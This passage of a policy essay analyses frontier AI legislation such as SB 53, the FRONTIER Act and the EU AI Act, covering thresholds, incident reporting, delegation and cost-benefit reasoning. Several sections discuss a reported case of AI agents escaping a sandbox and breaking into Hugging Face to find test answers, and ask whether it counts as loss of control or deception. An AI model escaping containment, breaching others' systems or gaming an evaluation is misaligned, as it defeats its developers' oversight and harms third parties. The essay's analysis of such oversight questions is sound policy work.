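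A law could also cover models according to what they can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order described a class of models with high performance at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A capability test is much closer to the real concern than compute or money, but nobody can apply it until a model has been built and tested. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous may also prefer not to test it.

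| Measure | When the developer knows whether it is covered | What the law may miss | What the law may cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models | Large models that newer ones have overtaken |
| Cost or revenue | From its accounts | Cheap models, or laboratories without sales | Expensive but harmless models |
| Demonstrated capability | After testing | Models that hide or fail to show an ability | Models that do well on a badly chosen test |

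Compute and test results work better in sequence than as alternatives. A statute can use compute to determine who has to test a model and tell the government about it, since a mistake at that stage does little harm, and then use the test results to determine who has heavier obligations.

### DeepSeek and the $100 million threshold

People sometimes claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek made SB 1047's $100 million threshold obsolete within months. In December 2024, three months after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour and excluding earlier research.

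Until 2027, SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the compute threshold, so the bill would have missed V3 even without the cost test. If V3 exposed a weakness in the cost test, the compute threshold had the same weakness, and California kept that threshold in SB 53.

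The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 partly addressed this by also covering any model trained with enough computation that people could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The State Assembly later removed this alternative and added the $100 million test, which could only shrink the law's coverage. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and the price of computation halved every two years, a developer could use nearly 8 × 10^26 operations six years later without being covered.

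The Senate's version would have been hard to apply because few if any models had used 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so developers would have had little to compare theirs with. It is also unclear whether California should have wanted to cover V3. The bill was about mass casualties, and neither a low price nor good results on general tests shows that a model could help cause them.

### What 10^25 and 10^26 mean now

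The two best-known compute thresholds have different legal effects. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained on more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold to the class because of its abilities or influence. In California and New York, a model trained on fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its abilities. A model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore be classed as having systemic risk in the EU without being a frontier model in either state.

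Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations by June 2025, so the European threshold no longer covers only a few leading models. The American threshold will probably also come to cover many models as computation gets cheaper.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act also uses 10^26. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the number but not lower it, although the stated aim is to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. This protects small developers from unexpectedly coming under the law, but it doesn't help if models can gain a dangerous ability with less compute. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends the opposite arrangement.

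The FRONTIER Act's text has another problem with small developers. SB 53 covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers anyone who has "trained" a frontier model, and it counts computation from the original training run as well as later adjustments. A university that downloaded a very large open-weight model and briefly trained it further might therefore count as a frontier developer. A court would probably avoid that result, but an added sentence in the bill could rule it out.

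### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

SB 53's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the July FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. In both, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

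"Foreseeable" limits the definition to dangers that somebody could have anticipated. That is fair to companies, but models acquire abilities that nobody predicted, and a danger that surprised everyone might not qualify. What is foreseeable also changes. In June 2026 a company could have argued that nobody expected its agents to break into a stranger's servers to cheat on a test, but that argument would be much harder to make now.

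Lawyers usually call something "material" if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. Neither text attaches a probability to the word. A one in ten chance of mass casualties would surely be material and a one in ten billion chance would not, but most of the argument about AI concerns probabilities in between. "Materially contribute" also raises the separate causal question of how much the model must contribute to the harm.

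The casualty and damage thresholds are precise but arbitrary, like a speed limit. Harm to 50 people falls one short of the casualty threshold, and a prosecutor cannot add $900 million of damage to make up the difference. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage under either text, a point the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 also makes. Lost income is less clear. If a cyberattack cost hospitals $1.2 billion, including $400 million from cancelled operations, a developer could argue that the property damage was only $800 million.

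The harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped twenty poisoners kill five people each, the 100 deaths would not count as a catastrophe unless a court treated the poisonings as one incident. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would count all 100. SB 53 has no comma before "arising from a single incident", so a lawyer could argue that the phrase limits only the property damage. The FRONTIER Act has a comma there, which makes it clearer that the phrase also covers deaths and injuries. A court would probably read SB 53 the same way, because the list of three things a model must do depends on that phrase.

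Both texts exclude information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion writes the idea of marginal risk into law, though it leaves a developer to decide how similar the information must be. The texts differ mainly in their other clauses.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons that counts | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Any help that is not publicly available, including with cyber weapons |
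| Theft of model weights | Report it if someone dies or is hurt | Report it |
| Loss of control | Report it if someone dies or is hurt | Report it |
| Deception of the developer | Report it if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

The last three rows come from the separate definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what a developer must report. In both texts, that definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Hashim and colleagues report that Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so Congress may vote on different wording.

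### An escape into a hospital network

Suppose a frontier model escapes during a test, gets into the computers of a group of hospitals and disrupts their equipment. Twelve patients suffer serious injuries, and the damage comes to $300 million. Neither figure reaches the threshold for a catastrophe in either text.

The model may still pose a catastrophic risk, because the definition concerns what it might do rather than what it has done. If it could as easily have disrupted a larger group of hospitals, the twelve injuries are evidence of a foreseeable risk to more than 50 people. Conversely, if a model injured 60 people in a way that nobody could have foreseen, a catastrophe would have occurred without a "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense.

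Legislators need both kinds of definition. A duty to take precautions has to refer to a risk, because it applies before anything has happened. A duty to report works better if it refers to an event, because a company can tell whether someone was hurt more easily than it can estimate a probability. The critical safety incident clause mostly refers to events, and it would cover the hospital case even though the harm is too small to count as a catastrophe.

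| What the escaped model does | Report under SB 53? | Report under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks through the hospitals' files | Probably not | Probably |
| Causes $300 million of damage but hurts nobody | Probably not | Probably |
| Causes $300 million of damage and 12 serious injuries | Yes, if the escape was a loss of control that caused the injuries | Yes, if the escape was a loss of control |
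| Seriously injures 60 people | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

Under SB 53, one patient's broken wrist could make the model's escape reportable, but $300 million of damage alone would not. The developer might also dispute whether the model caused the injuries, for example if patients got worse because ambulances were diverted. The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems by requiring a report whether or not anyone was hurt.

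### The July break-in and the reporting clause

The break-in at Hugging Face tested the reporting clause. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had confined its models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with one internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and Hugging Face itself stopped it.

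*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the clause that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, so they do not cover an incident that caused none. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

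Arnold and Llerena thought each part of this was arguable. The models got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to see whether its models would deceive it. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

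SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and the exclusion applies only to the deception category. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. California's Office of Emergency Services gave a more general defence, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

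That aim is reasonable, but the clause goes too far. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need a report to find out whether an incident shows increased risk, so it makes little sense to require one only after somebody has established that it does. The state would hear about 50 deaths without a report. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. This standard fits the purpose of reporting better, but is harder for a company to apply than a count of injuries.

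OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that by December, state legislators wanted to review SB 53 less than a year after it took effect.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in, since it does not require an injury. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets "loss of control" to include any escape from a sandbox, but asks Congress to define the term so that companies cannot dispute that interpretation. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models. Under the broad interpretation, the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges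 at OpenAI could each have required a report, which would be inconvenient for the company but not unreasonable.

### Undefined and circular terms

"Loss of control" could mean that a developer cannot stop a model, that it does not know what the model is doing, or that the model has done something without permission. OpenAI's agents fit the last two descriptions in July, but OpenAI could still shut them down once it noticed. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of it deliberately. Congress presumably does not want a report of every such release, but the July text does not exclude them.

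Neither text defines "serious injury". This would be easy to fix, because California's workplace safety law already defines the term using criteria such as a hospital stay, an amputation or permanent disfigurement.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is circular. A developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a new report, including its risk assessments. A modification is substantial if it is a significant change that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has to know whether a change requires an assessment before it can know whether the change is substantial. The bill directs officials to write clearer criteria within 180 days.

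"Imminent catastrophic risk" matters more because the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model over such a risk. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is ten years away, so on a literal reading the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court might well give the word its ordinary meaning instead, so neither the government nor the company could be sure of the Secretary's powers until a judge had ruled.

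The bill's most important test is whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Independent verification organisations would have to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate to reach those levels. The bill defines the levels as mitigation "adequate" to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test is therefore circular, because it uses "acceptable" and "adequate" to define each other.

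The comparison of benefits and risks gives the definition some content, but it uses the model's total benefits and total risk. It should weigh the cost of each further precaution against the harm that precaution would prevent. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. The benefits already outweigh the risk, so the developer could meet the definition with no safeguards. Yet a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $5 billion on average, and any sensible standard of care would require it.

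The bill also does not specify whose benefits count. A company and its customers might receive most of the $50 billion while other people bear most of the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the benefits against the risks, when they have a strong incentive to release their models. An outside organisation would check the largest developers' results, but it would have to use the same definition.

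### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", in the Supreme Court's words in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). People should be able to find out what the law requires before the government punishes them, and officials should not be able to decide case by case whom to pursue. Critics called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act too vague in this way when prosecutors used it against people who had broken a website's terms of service.

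Frontier developers would have a weaker vagueness complaint than those defendants. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. It also allowed more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, criminal penalties apply only to someone who wilfully violates an emergency order, and each order must state what it restricts.

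Developers could most reasonably complain about the reporting duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan describes fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. If a company decided that a brief escape was not a loss of control, and the Attorney General disagreed a year later, the penalty could in theory reach $365 million. The Office of Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", but the reporting duty is not yet a clear rule. A cautious company would report everything. That is tolerable when a report takes an hour to write, but the same uncertainty is much less tolerable in a duty to stop work.

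Bullock and Winter recommend writing a law's purpose into its text so that courts can interpret its terms accordingly, though they concede there is little evidence on how well this works. It should help with a phrase like "loss of control", which a judge can read broadly or narrowly, but not with a numerical threshold like 10^26, which a judge cannot read as 10^25 whatever the law's stated purpose.

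Congress could also add examples, stating that a model has escaped control if it gains internet access its developer meant to deny, but not if it merely crashes or gives a wrong answer. Companies would still have to guess about the cases in between, but they would know they must report an escape like the one in July.

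## Who decides what the statute leaves open

Congress can require a company to report an escaped model without knowing how to prevent the escape. A duty to prevent it is harder to write because nobody is sure which safeguards work, so legislatures often leave that choice to a government agency, the developer, or private assessors licensed by the government. They can also write a duty that takes effect only when a model shows a particular ability. Most of these options move the decision away from elected officials and toward people who understand the technology.

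### Rules written by an agency

A legislature delegates when it gives an agency the power to fill in or update a statute's details. A US agency usually does this through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a draft rule, invites comments from anyone, answers the important ones and issues a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does. A company that objects can ask a court to strike the rule down on the grounds that the agency reasoned badly or exceeded its powers.

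An agency can hire specialists, and it can revise a rule without a majority in both houses of Congress. But rulemaking is rarely quick. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied sixteen rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. An agency that finished an AI rule today on that schedule would have started around the time ChatGPT came out.

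Delegation also works badly if the agency lacks experts or cannot follow their advice. An executive order in June 2026 gave three agencies joint responsibility for a classified process to test AI models. One was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Trump administration had cut that agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

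In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office. One could defend this as democratic control, since voters elect the president and not the scientists. But outsiders will find it harder to trust a test result if they suspect politicians influenced it.

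### The developer's own plan

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a way for governments to regulate with less knowledge. Under management-based regulation, the government makes each company study its own hazards, write a plan to control them, and follow it. A government that wants cleaner air would do this instead of ordering every factory to install a certain filter or limiting how much soot each one emits. Coglianese and Lazer thought this worked best when companies differ too much for a single technology to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, because developers use different safeguards and nobody can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

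American meat plants have worked under such a system since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the steps at which meat could become contaminated, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records. Inspectors can read the records and test the meat for bacteria. Officials have no equally good test for whether an AI developer's plan has worked.

California's SB 53 is a management-based law. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety frameworks. This leaves the standards to the developers, who know the most about their models but also have the strongest interest in a cheap plan.

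Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning helps. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in states that required them to write plans, but the effect lasted only about six years. Companies may have run out of cheap improvements. If AI developers behave similarly, a planning law would help get them to adopt precautions they had overlooked but would do little to get them to adopt expensive ones.

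### Licensed private assessors

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that debates about AI policy concentrate on which rules to impose and neglect the institutions that produce rules. One remedy is a regulatory market, an idea Hadfield developed earlier with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private companies to work out how to achieve it. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these private regulators. The regulators compete for clients, so one that invents a better or cheaper test can profit from it, and it can pay the salaries that AI specialists expect. The government supervises the regulators and withdraws the licences of those that do bad work.

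The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Suppose an assessor can save $15 million a year by testing superficially, and its licence is worth $100 million. The threat of losing the licence deters this only if the yearly chance of getting caught is above 15 per cent. If officials wait for a catastrophe to expose bad work, the chance may be below 1 per cent. If they repeat one assessment in five, and catch superficial work four times out of five when they do, the chance is 16 per cent, just enough. The government therefore still needs some experts of its own to repeat assessments.

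For a regulatory market to work well, officials must also be able to state an acceptable outcome and tell whether a company has achieved it. They can't do either very precisely for catastrophic risk.

### Duties that wait for a capability

The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises to take a precaution if an AI model develops a specified ability. A legislature could turn such a promise into a legal duty. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, its developer would have to protect the weights against well-funded thieves. Legislators who disagree about the danger could still all vote for this, because those who think models will never have that ability would expect the duty never to apply.

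The drafters would have to set the trigger low enough to leave the developer time to install a safeguard. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a set of laboratory-planning tasks 80 per cent of the time, and its success rate doubles every six months. If the developer tests every three months and needs four months to install the safeguard, as many as seven months could pass between the model reaching the trigger and the safeguard being in place. The trigger would therefore have to be about 35 per cent. If the ability appeared suddenly, even a trigger that low could leave too little time.

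A registration system would let officials respond to dangers the drafters had not listed. In 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government, confidentially disclosing each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that new hires may legally work. Officials who learned of a serious danger could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

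This would quickly halt a model sold as a service, and it would reach foreign companies that wanted American customers. It would do little about criminals who had already downloaded the weights. The legislature would also have to limit the grounds for suspension, or it would give officials power over every large model in the country.

### How the FRONTIER Act divides the work

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, combines all these methods. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the summary by the Office of Lori Trahan. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

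| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each model it deploys |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly independent audit |
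| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would fill in most of the details. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the official would have to write rules on what a framework must contain, how to license verification organisations, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to create new duties. The official would also review the coverage thresholds every two years, but could only raise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes this post in a single line of its definitions, though it gives the post many duties. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote.

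The rules for verification organisations are more carefully designed. Under the U.S. House text, an organisation applying for a licence must submit its proposed tests and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes those tests obsolete. Congress would thus not have to choose a test, or amend the law when the test stopped working.

A verification organisation would report at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, for instance because a model had gained an unexpected ability, it would have seven days to send a new report. This is a kind of if-then duty, but a private expert decides when it applies. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the first, which would help to catch superficial work. An organisation that had approved inadequate precautions would lose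 its licence unless it could show that it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or planned to do, about the organisation's recommendations. The assessment clauses do not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might. A very large developer could therefore receive a bad report and continue much as before, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

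If Congress passed the July bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due in late August. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verification organisation four months later, very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. Its first report might not arrive until June 2029, 28 months after the bill became law. This timeline assumes the Under Secretary met the 180-day deadlines, which would be unusually fast for a new office.

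The summary includes no such wait for the emergency powers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it by making a new finding. If the developer demanded a quick hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

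The expiry dates are a sensible response to technical uncertainty, since officials may know much more about a model after three months than they did at first. They also make it harder for a temporary ban to continue through inertia. According to the summary, federal officials could restrict a frontier model for this reason only through these orders, so a president could not avoid the hearing by using another power.

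### State laws and the November revision

An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, drew the most criticism for its treatment of the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft would have preempted, or overridden, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

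The July bill was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still have enforced general laws such as negligence and fraud, protected children, and regulated how businesses used AI. The June draft's ban would have ended after three years, but the summary of the July bill gives no expiry date. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

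Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It keeps the verification organisations and the government's power to block a dangerous model, but has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Overriding state laws was the main attraction for companies that wanted a single set of rules, so removing that provision may make Republican votes harder to win.

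Congress can also leave a question open by not overriding state laws. Illinois required yearly audits while Congress was still debating them, and other states can see how the audits work before copying the requirement. But a developer will rarely train a separate model for each state, so California's legislators may in practice decide for Texans, who cannot vote for them.

Overriding state law is more defensible if a federal agency can adjust the rules that replace it. If the agency lacks that power, only Congress can correct a mistake, and Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

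### Who could stop a model under Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Hashim reports that it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The bill also differs from the July FRONTIER Act in how the government would stop a dangerous model.

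| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| When a judge becomes involved | After the order, if the developer objects | Before the order |
| Who approves the evaluators | The Under Secretary licenses them | They certify themselves |

The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the judge would not defer to either. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department would surely raise that harm, but the omission could matter in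 a close case.

Calvin also thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Bullock, co-author of the proposal for radical optionality, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Both criticisms seem right. The rating agencies competed in much this way even though they had at least some official supervision.

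Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Hashim, though very critical, thinks the draft improves on FRONTIER in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

The case for involving a court is stronger than critics tend to admit. If the government has been misusing emergency powers against Anthropic, as Winter and Bullock think, the company has good reason to want a judge involved before an official can shut down its main product. Its competitors might have the same reason under a different president.

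But a judge with no technical staff may need weeks to understand a danger that could spread in hours. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately for 14 days and require a court's approval for anything longer. This would let the government act quickly in an emergency while limiting the damage an official with a grudge could do before having to persuade a judge.

### What American courts allow

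Judges will also influence how these powers are used, however Congress divides them. Under the 1984 case *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

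The July FRONTIER Act expressly tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a court should give those rules considerable respect. But the bill does not list a rulemaking to define "loss of control". The Under Secretary might publish an interpretation anyway, but a judge could reject it and choose another. If Congress wants experts to settle the meaning of a technical term, it therefore has to say so in the statute.

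Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an old clause in the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. A court would probably be just as suspicious if the Under Secretary required every developer to get approval before releasing a model, relying on the power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Vague wording therefore gives an agency less flexibility than legislators might expect. They have to name the drastic powers they want it to have, as the SAFE AI Act draft does with limits on capability growth.

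The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can delegate to an agency, even when the statute delegates it clearly. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This requirement is usually easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to tighten it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court upheld, 6–3, a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telephone companies must pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. Congress had not named an amount, but it had limited the commission to collecting what was "sufficient" for that purpose.

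The same case is encouraging for laws that use private assessors. A private company calculated the payments, and the court accepted this because the commission supervised the company and made the final decision. Under FRONTIER, verification organisations would similarly send their findings to the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to stop the model. A law that let a private assessor make the final decision on whether a model could be released would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

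### Thresholds in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union has delegated more freely. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, raise or lower the 10^25 threshold as technology changes. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The US Congress cannot keep a veto of this kind. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress could not cancel an executive decision by itself. To overturn an agency's rule, both houses have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. American legislators will therefore find it harder than European ones to take back a power they have delegated, and have more reason to be careful about delegating it.

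The AI Act also leaves the choice of safeguards open. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do so. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this another way. The EU can update the code without reopening the Act, which took more than three years to pass. But the experts were unelected, and large companies can afford to attend more meetings than anyone else.

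An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a power like the Commission's, to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed it to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, which the legislature can ignore. The bill had passed the Senate by 37 votes to none, so even broad support may not protect a clause that lets officials expand a law later.

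The amendments also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The power the attorney general lost would not have made the break-in at Hugging Face reportable, because that power was limited to deciding which developers the law covered. To correct the reporting clause without a new statute, legislators would have had to let an official change the definition of an incident as well.

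Delegation is easiest to justify where an official's mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. If an agency wrongly extends a reporting duty to one more developer, the developer files unnecessary forms until the agency reverses the decision. Wrongly stopping a model could cost its developer billions of dollars. Yet under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, while the Under Secretary could never lower the compute threshold to make one more developer report. The emergency power is defensible because a disaster could happen before Congress votes, but it is much harder to see why changing who files reports should require an act of Congress.

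## Whether too much law or too little is harder to undo

An agency that requires unnecessary reports from a developer can drop the requirement. But a statute that needlessly holds back a technology may last for decades, and the damage from a disaster that a statute would have prevented may be permanent. Critics of early legislation point to nuclear power, which became much more expensive as safety rules multiplied. Supporters point to the ozone layer, which governments agreed to protect while scientists were still arguing about what was damaging it.

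### A break-even formula

Dividing a law's cost C by the harm H gives the break-even probability only if the law is certain to prevent the harm. Few laws are that reliable. If a law costs C a year and removes a share e of the danger, it is worth having when the yearly chance of disaster, p, satisfies

p > C/(eH)

Suppose the law costs $2 billion a year and the disaster would do $500 billion of harm.

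| Share of the danger the law removes (e) | Yearly chance of disaster at which the law breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| Zero or less | None |

Two legislators who both put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent should vote differently if one thinks the law would halve the risk and the other thinks it would remove a twentieth of it. Debates about AI laws concentrate on the chance of catastrophe (p), but the share of the risk a law would remove (e) is just as uncertain. OpenAI's agents reportedly had reasonable scores on their safety evaluations before they broke into Hugging Face, so a law requiring those evaluations might have removed almost none of the risk.

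The proportion by which a law reduces the danger, e, can also be negative. A strict law might drive developers to a country with no safety rules, or users to models that nobody monitors. If a law is equally likely to halve the danger or increase it by a tenth, its average e is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

### What AI laws cost

Measured values of C for frontier AI laws are hard to find because the laws are so new, and Winter and Bullock are only predicting that the burdens will be negligible.

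Such predictions can differ widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the European Union's planned AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It drew on a study for the European Commission that had put the extra cost of a high-risk AI system at up to 17 per cent. Researchers from that study objected that the figure applied only to companies with no existing quality controls, and only to the small share of AI systems the law would class as high-risk.

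*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) measured the effects of an older European technology law, the General Data Protection Regulation. After the privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps probably had little value. But a company's compliance budget would not include the lost value of an app, or an AI model, that nobody made.

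Even a cheap law has to reduce risk enough to justify its cost. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on reports, a reporting law would cost them $50 million a year in total. If it removed 1 per cent of the risk of the same $500 billion disaster, the law would break even if the yearly chance of that disaster was 1 per cent.

### When to wait

Suppose a technology has a one in four chance of being dangerous and is otherwise harmless. If it is dangerous, it has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing the $500 billion disaster. The $2 billion law would halve the danger, preventing $2.5 billion of harm a year on average, so it looks worth passing today. But suppose researchers will find out within a year whether the technology is dangerous. The table gives the law's average net benefit over ten years, without discounting.

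| | Congress can repeal the law | Congress can never repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it now | $18.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait a year, then pass it only if the technology is dangerous | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Wait a year, by which time the law no longer works | $0 | $0 |

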